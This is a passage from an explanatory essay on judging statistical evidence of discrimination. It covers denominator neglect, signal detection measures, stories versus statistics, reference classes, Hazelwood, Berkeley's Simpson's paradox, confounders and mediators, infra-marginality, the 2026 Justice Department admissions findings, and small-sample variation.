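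The effect should change if people don't expect an even split. In another committee experiment, the minority came from Rhode Island and the majority from the other 49 states, so nobody would expect equal numbers. People who saw the accepted applicants judged the decision-maker less biased against the minority than people who saw the rejected applicants did.

Participants may have suspected that the pool had so few women because of earlier discrimination. That could explain why people who saw the hired teachers rated the principal as biased against women, but not why people who saw the rejected applicants rated him as biased against men.

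Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the effect either. In an experiment in which men were the minority and the employer was dismissing staff, about 96% of participants answered the comprehension questions correctly and could work out the missing half when asked. The effect remained among those participants. In another experiment, on college admissions, the effect disappeared when a prompt asked participants to calculate the missing half before judging. A prompt simply to think about the case did not remove the effect.

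When an employer laid off Southerners far more often than Northerners, participants rated it as more biased against Southerners than when it did the reverse. But people who saw only the employees it kept could miss a very large bias. In one condition, Southerners were 30% of the staff, 50% of those the employer kept and 10% of those it laid off, so the employer had kept 83% of Southerners and 36% of Northerners. People who saw that half of the remaining staff were Southerners gave an average rating of 5.51, close to neutral and on the side of bias against Southerners.

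Hsee and Li show why the denominator matters with an example of two firms that each hire half of their applicants. The hiring rates in the last two columns can be calculated from the shares.

| Firm | Women among those hired | Women among those rejected | Share of female applicants hired | Share of male applicants hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

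Women are much more likely than men to get a job at firm A, but someone who sees only the workforce would suspect the firm of discriminating against women. Firm B has more women on its staff but hires them at a lower rate.

The framing also changed what people did. Supporters of Joe Biden and Donald Trump expected to write an essay about their vote, which a research assistant would pass or fail, affecting their earnings. They learned that the assistant had already read essays by 36 Biden supporters and 12 Trump supporters and had passed half of each group. Some saw only the passes and others only the failures, and each list had 18 Biden supporters and 6 Trump supporters. People in both camps were more likely to ask for a different assistant when they saw the list on which their side appeared to do badly. Among Biden supporters, 51% of those who saw the failures asked for one, compared with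 11% of those who saw the passes. Among Trump supporters, 41% of those who saw the passes did so, compared with 16% of those who saw the failures.

### Accuracy and readiness to suspect

Someone who reports more discrimination than others may be better at detecting it or may need less evidence. Researchers can use signal detection theory to distinguish these possibilities. An observer can report discrimination that occurred (a hit), report discrimination that did not occur (a false alarm), fail to report discrimination that occurred (a miss), or correctly report that there was none (a correct rejection). Sensitivity is the ability to tell cases with discrimination from cases without it, and response bias is the readiness to report discrimination whether or not it occurred.

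Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 100 pay decisions, of which 50 are unfair. Ana flags 40 of the unfair decisions and 20 of the fair ones, and Ben flags 30 of the unfair decisions and 10 of the fair ones. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For Ana this gives 0.84 − (−0.25), and for Ben 0.25 − (−0.84). Both come to 1.09, so they are equally good at telling fair decisions from unfair ones. They differ in their criterion, c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z-scores. It is −0.29 for Ana and +0.29 for Ben, and a higher number means that the observer demands more evidence.

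A researcher who showed Ana and Ben only unfair decisions would conclude that Ana is better at detecting discrimination, because she spots 80% of the cases and Ben spots 60%. A researcher who showed them only fair decisions would prefer Ben, who raises half as many false alarms. Merritt (2026) argues in *A missed opportunity* that the usual quantitative methods in research on prejudice mix up accuracy and readiness to see discrimination in this way. The scar experiment, for instance, could record false alarms but no misses.

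Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, designed a task that contains both kinds of case. Participants first learned how a company decides on pay rises. Each employee has three performance scores and deserves a rise if the average is above 3.5. Participants had to work out this rule by predicting decisions until they got 18 out of 20 right. They then heard that there had been complaints of bias and reviewed 256 close decisions, each with the employee's name, portrait and scores. They were asked to flag decisions that looked biased and needed a closer look. In the basic version, the company refused a rise to half of the women who deserved one and gave a rise to half of the men who did not.

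The five studies varied this set-up. The effects in the table are differences in the criterion, measured in standard deviations of the evidence. A larger number means that people were more willing to flag a decision, whether or not it was fair.

| Study | What participants judged | Effect of a refusal, compared with a rise | Effect of a match with the expected pattern (woman refused, man rewarded) |
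|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A panel that wrongs women and favours men | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 2 | The same panel, or one that wrongs men and favours women | 0.24 for the panel that wrongs women | 0.10 for the panel that wrongs women, about zero for the other |
| 3 | A panel whose errors have nothing to do with sex | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 4 | A panel that assigns staff to two equally good departments | None | 0.02, not significant |
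| 5 | No panel: participants award the rises themselves | 0.29 | 0.02, not significant |

Whether a decision did harm had the larger effect. The first study's estimates imply that participants flagged about 83% of unfair refusals and 24% of fair ones, compared with 66% of undeserved rises and 11% of deserved ones. The fifth study suggests a possible reason. People who made the awards themselves tended to grant a rise when in doubt, so refusals would more often differ from their own choices. They may have been generous about pay without being especially quick to blame discrimination.

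Expectations about who the victim is had a smaller effect. People are readier to call an unfair decision biased when it fits the familiar pattern in which women lose and men gain. This effect did not come from a belief that women deserve rises more, because it was absent when participants made the awards themselves. In the first study it partly reflected the facts, since the panel wronged only women. In the third study the panel no longer wronged only women, and a small effect remained. In the second study, participants who faced a panel that wronged men lost the usual expectation but did not come to expect the opposite.

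The participants' overall verdicts were asymmetric in the same way. They rated each panel on a scale from 0 (bias against men) to 4 (bias against women), with 2 meaning no systematic bias. The panel that wronged women averaged 3.01, while the panel that wronged men just as often averaged 1.62, much closer to neutral. The panel whose errors were unrelated to sex averaged 2.24, slightly toward bias against women. The same expectation therefore led people to underrate real discrimination against men and to see a little discrimination against women where there was none.

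If women really are the usual victims in some setting, an observer who can't see the evidence clearly will make fewer errors by relying on that expectation. The best criterion also depends on how serious each kind of error is. In the first study a quarter of the decisions were unfair, and the average participant's criterion was 0.15, which implies about 16 misses and 31 false alarms in 256 decisions. A criterion of about 0.66 would minimize total errors, with 28 misses and 13 false alarms. But participants were choosing cases for further review, where a false alarm takes some of an investigator's time and a miss leaves someone underpaid. A lower criterion made sense for that purpose, but would make less sense for deciding whom to punish.

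Only better sensitivity reduces both errors at the same time, and the experiments hardly changed sensitivity. Men were slightly more accurate than women in every study, and women were slightly more willing to flag decisions in the first three studies combined. Jakob and colleagues doubt that either difference holds for men and women in general. In the first study, 40% of the women who started dropped out, compared with 24% of the men, so those who finished may not have been typical.

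The task counts a hit whenever a participant flags a decision that breaks the scoring rule, even in the third study, where the errors fell equally on both sexes. It therefore measures how well people spot unfair decisions, but not how well they tell discrimination from ordinary mistakes. All the participants and portraits were White, so the results may not carry over to judgements about race.

### Stories that outlast figures

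People also have to remember the evidence when they form an opinion later. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, found that the effect of statistics on people's beliefs faded by 73% in a day, while the effect of stories faded by 32%. Their experiments concerned reviews of imaginary products, not discrimination. Participants guessed how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of each product was positive. Before guessing, some learned a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. Others read one reviewer's account, such as a man's description of stale fish and a rude waiter. Everyone guessed again the next day.

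Participants also gave estimates as soon as they received the information, so the researchers could separate a story's initial effect from how much of it lasted. If a callback rate and an interview with a rejected applicant each shifted a reader's estimate by 10 points, then at these average rates of fading, 2.7 points of the callback rate's effect would remain after a day, compared with 6.8 points of the interview's.

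Most of the difference came from people forgetting the information altogether. In a 2022 working paper on the same experiments, Graeber and colleagues report that participants failed to recall the information in 73% of cases when it was a statistic and 39% when it was a story. Among those who remembered the type of information and whether it was favourable, the effects of statistics and stories lasted about equally well. The gap also grew when people had to keep track of more products, because one set of numbers is easily confused with another. Asking people to imagine a typical review when they read a statistic helped them remember it.

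If people also remember stories better than statistics when the subject is discrimination, stories will have an advantage whichever conclusion they support. A reader may remember one woman's account of losing a promotion long after forgetting that the firm promotes women and men equally often. Another may remember a profile of a successful Black executive and forget that employers call back Black applicants less often than similar white applicants. Which stories people hear depends partly on what journalists and campaigners choose to tell.

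Stories can keep some influence even after people learn that they are irrelevant. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) had 1,500 participants estimate what share of analysts rated an imaginary company positively. Participants received one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a short story that supported it, and knew there was an even chance it was about a different company. When they learned that it was about a different company, they should have ignored it. The bare recommendation still moved their estimates by about 1 percentage point, and the recommendation with a story moved them by 4.2 points.

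The remaining effect persisted when participants knew from the start that the information was irrelevant, so it did not depend on a late correction. It disappeared when the stories were neutral in tone, which suggests that the favourable or unfavourable description caused it. People were more confident after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant recommendation, although their estimates were further off. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them.

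These experiments also bear on discrimination only indirectly. Participants learned that the story was about another company, not that someone had made it up, so the closest parallel is a true account of discrimination that people attach to the wrong employer. The 4-point effect is small, and a correction removed most of the impression the story had made. Still, an employer wrongly accused of discrimination might not fully recover its reputation after the accusation is withdrawn, and a worker wrongly accused of inventing a complaint might not either.

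*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers that compared how persuasive anecdotes and statistics are. Anecdotes had more influence when emotional engagement was high, as with severe threats, health issues or matters that affected the audience personally. Statistics had more influence when engagement was low, as with milder threats or problems that affected other people.

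The meta-analysis's finding does not contradict the memory experiments, since figures may persuade people more when they first hear them and still fade faster. Applied to discrimination, it would mean that readers who feel their own group is under threat respond more to the individual cases in a report, while readers with no personal stake respond more to the rates. This remains a prediction, because the meta-analysis covers persuasion in general. It would apply equally to a man reading about bias against male nurses and a woman reading about bias against female managers.

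## Which group's rate to look at

Anyone who prefers statistics to anecdotes still has to choose which group's rate to use. Suppose a 45-year-old Black woman applies to a clothing shop owned by a large US company and hears nothing. In Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment on 108 such companies, women heard back about as often as men, Black applicants less often than White ones, and applicants over 40 slightly less often than younger ones. Clothing shops tended to favour women. The applicant belongs to all these groups, and their rates lead to different conclusions about how employers treat people like her.

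Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group whose rate someone uses to judge a claim or a case. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek explains that one event belongs to many classes and that its probability can change with the class. He argues that the problem affects all the main theories of probability and that the solution is to treat every probability as conditional. On this view, she has one probability of a callback as a woman and another as a woman over 40, but none that is independent of any group.

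An older answer, from Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But there can be more than one way to narrow a class. Black women and women over 40 are both narrower groups than women, neither contains the other, and their rates may differ. Each narrowing also leaves fewer cases to count, down to a single person in the narrowest class.

Readers can often work out which group's rate to use from the claim in dispute, but not from the statistics themselves. It helps to ask what is being claimed, who made the decisions behind it, and what causal role the factor dividing the groups played. The relevant figures for a claim that one shop turns away older women are those on that shop's applicants, and national rates hardly bear on it. The causal role matters because either the applicants or the employer may determine a factor such as the type of job. If older applicants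 happen to seek jobs that attract more competition, a fair comparison should match applicants by job, but if the employer pushes them towards those jobs, matching by job hides what the employer did.

### Who could have had the job

*Hazelwood Sch. Dist. v. United States*, a 1977 U.S. Supreme Court case, was a dispute over which group of teachers to compare a school district's hiring with. In 1973 the federal government sued Hazelwood, a district in the north of St. Louis County, Missouri, alleging that it discriminated against Black teachers. Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, had covered public employers since March 1972. In the school years 1972–73 and 1973–74, Hazelwood hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 (3.7%) were Black.

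Whether 15 Black teachers is a low number depends on the Black share of the people Hazelwood could have hired. If that share is p and race played no part, the expected number of Black teachers among n hires is np, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of √(np(1 − p)). With a share of 5.7%, the expected number is 23.1 and the standard deviation is 4.7, so 15 is 1.7 standard deviations below the expected number. The shares in this table come from the opinion, and the other columns follow from the formulas.

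| Comparison group | Black share | Expected among 405 hires | Where 15 falls, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazelwood's pupils | 2.3% | 9.3 | 1.9 above |
| Teachers in St. Louis County, without the city | 5.7% | 23.1 | 1.7 below |
| Teachers in some other districts of the county | 10% | 40.5 | 4.2 below |
| Teachers in the county and the city | 15.4% | 62.4 | 6.5 below |

The Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as a reason to suspect that race had influenced hiring. The same 15 hires raise that suspicion in the last two rows but not in the first two.

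The trial court had compared the racial makeup of Hazelwood's teachers with that of its pupils and found nothing suspicious. The Supreme Court rejected this comparison because pupils are not candidates for teaching jobs. The remaining dispute was over whether to include the city of St. Louis, which had been trying to keep its teaching staff half Black. Hazelwood argued that this policy distorted the figure for the wider area. The government replied that the city belonged to the same labour market, and Justice Stevens pointed out in dissent that about a third of Hazelwood's new teachers lived there.

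The Court left open whether to use 5.7% or 15.4% and sent the case back with a list of questions for the trial court. These included whether the city's policy was already in force in 1970, when the census figures were collected, how many teachers the policy had drawn away from Hazelwood, and whether Black teachers in the city would have preferred to work in the suburbs. These are causal questions about who would have been available to Hazelwood.

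The Court also allowed that the right share might lie somewhere in between. That would have helped the government, since 15 hires is more than two standard deviations below the expected number for any share above about 6.1%, and more than three below for any share above about 7.7%. Even a 5.7% share would not show that Hazelwood hired fairly. If the district had drawn teachers at random from a pool that was 5.7% Black, it would have hired 15 or fewer Black teachers slightly less than 5% of the time. Justices Stevens and Brennan both observed that a shortfall small enough to be chance is no evidence of fair hiring.

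The period matters as well as the place. In 1973–74 Hazelwood employed 22 Black teachers among 1,231, or 1.8%. Even against the 5.7% share, that is more than five standard deviations too few. But many of those teachers had joined before Title VII applied, and Hazelwood had hired no Black teacher at all until 1969. The composition of the whole staff therefore reflects decades of hiring, while the legal question was what the district had done since March 1972. (The Court's arithmetic holds up, apart from one disparity that it calls more than fourfold and that comes to 3.9 before rounding.)

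Hazelwood argued that data on its applicants would be stronger evidence than a comparison with the labour market, and the Court agreed that reliable applicant data would be very relevant. Hazelwood received 2,373 applications for 282 vacancies in 1972–73, but the parties disagreed about whether the record showed how many came from Black teachers. That number would have allowed a direct comparison of the success rates of Black and White applicants.

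Applicants can also be the wrong denominator. If an employer's recruiting keeps members of one group from applying, a comparison of applicants will miss it. In the 1960s, for example, Hazelwood's recruiters visited mostly White colleges and did not seriously recruit at either of Missouri's two mostly Black four-year colleges.

### Berkeley's admissions in 1973

An overall average can show a gap that the people making the decisions did not cause. The standard example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, for the autumn of 1973. Berkeley admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied and 35% of the 4,321 women, according to *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, a University of Pennsylvania teaching page drawn from a statistics textbook. With so many applicants, chance can't explain a gap of nine points.

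Each department ran its own admissions, however. These are the figures for the six largest, which received just over a third of all applications.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
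| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Across the six departments combined, men's admission rate was 15 points higher than women's, yet women had a higher rate than men in four departments and only a slightly lower one in the other two. The overall gap arose because men and women applied to different departments. Departments A and B admitted more than 60% of their applicants, and 51% of the men applied to them, compared with 7% of the women. Most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes.

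Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A difference that holds within subgroups shrinks, disappears or reverses in the combined data. In the strict form, the difference runs in one direction in every subgroup and in the opposite direction in the total. The Berkeley data don't quite fit that form, because men had higher admission rates in departments C and E, but the mechanism is the same.

The University of Pennsylvania page removes the effect of where people applied by using the same mix of applicants to weight each department's admission rates for men and women. If both groups had applied to departments in the same proportions as the whole pool, with 933 of 4,526 in department A, 585 in B and so on, the overall rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women.

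Nearly all of that four-point advantage for women comes from department A. Without A, the reweighted rates are 33% for both sexes. The advantage also depends on the mix of departments used for the reweighting. If both sexes had applied where the women did, both rates would have been 30%. If both had applied where the men did, the rates would have been 51% for women and 45% for men. None of these mixes is the correct one, because each suits a slightly different question, but the large advantage for men disappears under all three.

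Berkeley was not sued over the 44% and 35% admission rates, though writers often say it was, and that it won when statisticians looked at the departments. The Refsmmat Report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) corrects this error, which the blog's author found repeated in textbooks and scientific articles. Peter Bickel, one of the statisticians who analysed the data, told the Wall Street Journal that an associate dean had feared a lawsuit.

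### When adjusting for a factor hides discrimination

Suppose the claim is that Berkeley's admissions committees treated women worse than men. Department is then a confounder because it is related to both an applicant's sex and their chance of admission, which creates a misleading gap between men's and women's overall admission rates. The committees did not decide who applied to them, so a fair test has to compare men and women who applied to the same department.

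A critic can reply that women's choice of department was not free. Teachers may have discouraged girls from mathematics, and a department may have had a reputation for treating women badly. The choice would then be a mediator, a step through which discrimination acts. Comparing men and women within departments misses discrimination at that step, because it measures only what happened afterward.

The critic and the defender of the committees can both be right, because they are answering different questions. The within-department figures are good evidence about the committees, but not about whether schools had treated girls fairly ten years earlier, or whether the university gave too few places to the subjects that women chose. The university might have admitted more women by spreading its money differently, without any committee changing a decision.

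In other cases, the same variable could be a confounder or a mediator, and the figures alone can't show which it is. Suppose a firm hires 100 men and 100 women who are equally qualified for every job. Eighty men and 20 women work in sales for $60,000, and the others work in the office for $40,000. Men average $56,000 and women $44,000. Within each job, men and women earn the same, so an analyst who adjusts for job title will report no gap.

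If all the employees got the job they asked for, the analyst is right to adjust for job title, and the manager has not treated women worse. If the manager put men in sales and women in the office regardless of what they wanted, job title is a mediator, and the whole $12,000 is the result of discrimination. The payroll is identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about how people came to hold their jobs, such as who applied for sales and was refused. The same adjustment would also hide discrimination by a manager who steered men away from the better-paid work.

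Whether to hold a factor equal can depend on the question. Suppose earlier employers denied Black workers promotions, so that Black applicants for a senior post now have less experience as managers. Someone judging the employer who fills that post should compare applicants with equal experience, because this employer did not cause the difference. Someone judging the labour market as a whole should not, because the missing experience is a result of discrimination in that market.

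Likewise, adjusting a pay comparison for performance ratings makes sense when the ratings are accurate. But if the manager accused of underpaying women also wrote the ratings, adjusting for them may mean treating the manager's bias as a measure of the women's work.

### Gaps that an average hides

Overall averages also hide gaps. In 1966 Ida Phillips applied for an assembly trainee job at the aerospace company Martin Marietta. The company told her it was not accepting women with pre-school-age children, although it employed men who had them. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971) the Supreme Court noted that women made up 70–75% of the applicants for the job and 75–80% of the people hired. Women as a group were therefore at least as likely as men to be hired.

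This could happen with numbers within those ranges. Suppose, for example, that 720 women and 280 men apply, and the company hires 77 women and 23 men. The hiring rates are 10.7% for women and 8.2% for men. If 120 of the women have small children and none of them are hired, the rate for the other 600 women is 12.8%. The comparison relevant to Phillips's complaint is between mothers of small children, whose rate is zero, and fathers of small children, whose rate is about 8%.

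The lower courts had ruled against Phillips because the company had excluded her for a combination of sex and something else. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an employer could not have one hiring policy for women with small children and another for men with them. But it let the company try to prove on remand that family duties interfered more with a mother's work than with a father's. The company's own rule had defined this subgroup, so nobody had to search the data to find it.

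In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five Black women sued over layoffs at a St. Louis plant that let go the most recently hired workers first. According to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who made the case famous in 1989, General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in the layoffs. The judge allowed the women to claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not discrimination against Black women specifically. He rejected the sex claim because the company had employed women for years, although those women were White. He told the plaintiffs to pursue the race claim in a separate lawsuit that other workers had already brought.

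An invented example shows how much this method can miss. Suppose 100 equally qualified people from each of four groups apply to a factory.

| | Men hired | Women hired | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| White applicants | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| All applicants | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 120 of 400 |

The factory hires 30% of men and 30% of women, and 30% of Black and 30% of White applicants. Yet it hires Black women and White men at half the rate of Black men and White women. Such an exact balance would be rare. If the factory treated only Black women badly and hired 40% of each other group, the comparisons by sex and by race would each show a gap of 10 points, half the real gap between Black women and the other groups.

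The appeal court upheld the result in 1977 because of the seniority system but declined to endorse all of the judge's reasoning. Later courts have accepted claims by Black women as a group. The judge had worried that combining traits would create endless protected classes. Statisticians have a similar worry, because some subgroup will usually look badly treated by chance. This concern came up again when workers over fifty challenged their layoffs in the Karlo case. A subgroup deserves most attention when a rule, a remark or an earlier study points to it before anyone looks at the results.

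### Average scores and a common cutoff

Universities admit people partly on test scores, and those who accuse them of discrimination often compare the average scores of the people admitted in each group. These averages cover the wrong people. Suppose 100 applicants from group A and 300 from group B have these scores.

| Score | Group A applicants | Group B applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 180 |
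| 80 | 20 | 90 |
| 90 | 60 | 30 |

A college admits everyone who scores 80 or more, without knowing anyone's group. Admitted students average 87.5 in group A (20 people at 80 and 60 at 90) and 82.5 in group B (90 people at 80 and 30 at 90). Three-quarters of the admitted group A students scored above the group B average. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that group B faced a lower bar, although the bar was the same.

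A double standard shows up in how a college treats people near the borderline, or margin, but a group's average also depends on the people well inside it, and one group may have many more of those. Economists call this the infra-marginality problem.

Averages can also hide a double standard. Suppose the college admits everyone from group A with 80 or more. From group B, it admits everyone with 90 but only 10 of the 90 people with 80. The admitted students in both groups average 87.5, even though at a score of 80 the college admits everyone from group A and only one in nine from group B.

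It is better to compare admission rates at the same score. In the first scheme the rates match at every score, and in the second they are 100% and 11% at a score of 80. This comparison includes rejected applicants as well as successful ones. It still leaves out whatever the college considers besides the score, and the experts in the trial over Harvard's admissions disagreed about which of those factors to include.

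### The Justice Department's findings of 2026

In 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from using race in admissions, but let them consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives. In 2026 the Justice Department announced that several medical and law schools had continued to favour Black and Hispanic applicants over White and Asian ones, in breach of Title VI, the law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes. The findings rest partly on internal documents and partly on statistics, some of which are much stronger than others.

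Some statistics cited as evidence of discrimination are averages of the kind just described. When the Justice Department (2026) closed its investigation of the medical school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in May, it cited the lower average qualifications of the Black and Hispanic applicants the school had admitted. In October it cited a similar gap in mean scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test, against UCLA's law school (Hollingsworth 2026, *Justice Department finds UCLA law school illegally used race in admissions*). A common cutoff would produce a gap like this if the groups' applicants differed in their scores.

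The Justice Department's letter on Yale's medical school, *United States' April 11, 2025 Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026), also relies on averages. Its tables give the median score on the MCAT, the medical school admission test, for each entering class.

| Entering class | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 517 | 518 | 523 | 523 |
| 2024 | 517 | 519 | 524 | 523 |
| 2025 | 518 | 517 | 524 | 524 |

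The department inferred from the gap that Yale considers a much broader range of Black and Hispanic applicants than of White or Asian ones. Medians for admitted students can't establish that, because they leave out the applicants Yale considered and turned down. The department also said that Black students' scores declined in 2025, but in its own table they rose by a point.

The steadiness of the gap is somewhat better evidence. If Yale had relied heavily on race for the class of 2023 and then stopped, the gap should have narrowed. It didn't, which suggests that a preference continued or that something else now has the same effect.

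The Justice Department reported that 93% of White and "certain Asian" students at the University of California, Davis, medical school had scores at or above the average Black student's. That figure has the same weakness as the averages, and it is unclear from the word "certain" which Asian students the department counted.

Its other figure for Davis is stronger evidence, because infra-marginality can't explain it. The school admitted Black and Hispanic applicants at up to six times the rate of White and Asian applicants, although the Black and Hispanic applicants had lower academic qualifications on average. Under a common academic cutoff, the lower-scoring group gets in less often, as in the example, where 40% of group B succeeded against 80% of group A. Something other than academic records must have favoured Black and Hispanic applicants at Davis.

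Davis says openly that it weighs more than grades. One other factor may be the "Davis Scale", which gives applicants credit for disadvantages such as low family income or parents with little education. An analyst could compare applicants with equal scores and equal places on the scale. If the racial gap disappeared, that would be good evidence that reviewers did not favour anyone for their race beyond what the scale gave them. But it would not answer the department's main charge, that the school designed the scale as a substitute for race. The scale is a confounder when the question is whether reviewers discriminated, but a mediator when the question is whether the people who adopted it did, so evidence about why they adopted it matters more to that charge than any further adjustment.

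The strongest statistics compare applicants with similar records. At Yale, the department found, a Black applicant had as much as 29 times higher odds of an interview than an Asian applicant with similar academic credentials. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean 29 times the chance. If the Asian applicant's chance were 5%, the Black applicant's would be 60%, or 12 times as high. If the Asian applicant's chance were 50%, the Black applicant's would be 97%, about twice as high. "As much as" also means that 29 is the largest of several figures, and the analysis is preliminary, according to the letter.

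According to the Justice Department's *United States' April 18, 2025 Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026), a Black applicant to Duke's law school in 2025 was about 3.5 times as likely to be admitted as an Asian applicant with similar LSAT scores and grades. The department also reported that the median LSAT scores of rejected White and Asian applicants, 167 to 169, were higher than those of admitted Black applicants, 164 and 166. These medians rule out a cutoff based on the LSAT alone, but not a race-blind standard that also counts essays and work experience, since a selective school with such a standard will reject many people with high scores.

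An unmeasured factor would need to have a large effect on admission and differ greatly between the groups to account for the ratio of 3.5. Suppose 70% of Black applicants and 20% of Asian applicants with the same scores and grades had another quality that Duke valued, such as having overcome hardship. If that quality tripled a person's chance of admission, Black applicants would get in 1.7 times as often as Asian applicants. The ratio would reach 3.5 only if Duke admitted nobody without that quality. A small difference in essays or work experience can't produce a ratio that size. A large weight on background might, if background differs enough between the groups. The department argues that Duke used background factors as a stand-in for race.

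The schools deny discriminating or have said they follow the law. UCLA's medical school called its process "based on merit" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). UC Davis strongly disagreed with the findings and described its admissions as individualized. Duke said it was reviewing the letter and was committed to following the law, according to the Associated Press' *DOJ accuses Duke law school of favoring Black applicants* (2026). Yale entered settlement talks, and ABC News' *Yale faces backlash for talks with the Justice Department regarding its admissions* (2026) quotes one law professor who thinks Yale does not "even come close" to breaking the law.

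None of these replies includes a rival analysis of the data, and courts have not tested the department's analysis. In discussing Duke, the law firm LCW points out that a findings letter is not a court ruling. The UCLA medical school case has gone furthest, because private plaintiffs had already sued in 2025 and the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California let the department join them in February (*Order on Motion to Intervene*, 2026).

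In July the Regents of the University of California told the court, in their *Notice of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff-Intervenor's Amended Complaint-in-Intervention* (2026), that the school receives more than 10,000 applications for about 175 places and uses a race-neutral review of each applicant. In the motion, the Regents challenge the penalties the government wants, chiefly the return of research grants, and leave the statistics for later. None of the major filings that Georgetown Law lists up to 19 August 2026 decides whether the school discriminated.

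## Why small samples mislead

A narrower group often gives a more relevant rate, but it leaves fewer cases to count. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, measures the cost. For a true rate p and n independent cases it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If an employer hires 30% of applicants, the standard error of the hiring rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 10 percentage points, for a group of 20 applicants and about 2 points for a group of 500. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of applicants, so halving it takes four times as many.

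### Small units at both ends of a ranking

In a hypothetical chain, every branch recruits from a pool that is half female and pays no attention to sex. A branch that hires 10 people has a 5.5% chance of hiring two women or fewer, and the same chance of hiring eight or more. A branch that hires 1,000 will almost always end up with between 45% and 55% women. If someone ranks the branches by their share of women, small branches will fill the top and the bottom of the list. A reporter who looks at only one end could write that small branches shut women out, or that they shut men out, depending on which end it is.

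*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes this pattern in US kidney cancer rates. The counties with the lowest rates are mostly rural, but so are the counties with the highest rates, and the two are often next to each other. Clean air and fresh food are therefore a poor explanation for the low rates. In a county of 100 people, a single case is enough to move the county from the lowest group to the highest. Rates in the smallest counties ranged from 0 to 20 per 100,000, while the largest counties all had rates of about 5.

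Wainer and a colleague also looked at fifth-grade reading scores in 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. If size made no difference, one or two of the 50 smallest schools would be among the top 50. Six were, and nine were among the bottom 50. Advocates of small schools had pointed out that such schools were common at the top without mentioning that they were also common at the bottom, and large foundations had paid to break up big schools. Overall, fifth-grade scores were unrelated to school size, and eleventh-graders did better in larger schools.

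North Carolina rewarded the schools whose scores rose most. The economist Alex Tabarrok noted in a message on Andrew Gelman's blog (2005) that the smallest tenth of schools won the highest honours 27% of the time, and the largest tenth about 1% of the time. The worst results also came from the smallest schools. An agency that investigated the employers with the widest gaps between groups would likewise visit mostly small ones, including some that had not discriminated.

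### Why a handful of cases feels like enough

Even trained researchers misjudge how much small samples vary. In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), Tversky and Kahneman asked 84 people at two meetings of psychologists to suppose that an experiment on 20 people had confirmed their theory, with a result 2.23 standard errors from zero. They then asked how likely it was that 10 more people, tested separately, would give a significant result by a one-tailed test. The median answer was 85%.

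The right answer is about 48%. If the first result is exactly the true effect, a sample of 10 will on average give a result of 2.23 × √(10/20), or 1.58 standard errors. The test requires 1.645, so the second experiment will miss significance slightly more than half the time. Only nine of the 84 respondents gave an answer between 40% and 60%.

People expect the rate in a small random sample to be close to the true rate, as it will be in a very large one. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake belief in the law of small numbers, a play on the law of large numbers. People also expect chance to correct itself. Suppose a firm hires without regard to sex from an evenly split pool, and its first 10 hires happen to be men. About 20 of the next 40 should be men, so the best forecast for all 50 is 60% men. Later hires dilute the early run but don't cancel it. Someone who expects the firm to be back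 at 50% may mistake the remaining gap for bias.

If each of five promotions were equally likely to go to a man or a woman, at least four would go to the same sex three times in eight. A split like that looks like a pattern, but it can easily happen by chance.

Another question shows why experience doesn't correct the belief. A student gets a striking result with 40 animals, then repeats the experiment with 20 and gets a weaker result in the same direction. Chance could easily produce the difference, but respondents most often advised looking for an explanation. Similarly, a firm might hire two of ten female applicants one year and four of ten the next. Managers could credit their new training and critics the threat of a lawsuit, and neither would learn how much such figures vary by chance.

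People also make the opposite mistake with large samples, trusting them too little. *A Model of Non-Belief in the Law of Large Numbers* (Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond, 2014) starts from a 1972 experiment in which people estimated how often a fair coin would come up heads. The median participant saw about a one-in-five chance that the share of heads would be between 45% and 55%, whether the coin was flipped 10, 100 or 1,000 times. That is close to the true chance for 10 flips, which is one in four, but for 1,000 flips a share in that range is almost certain.

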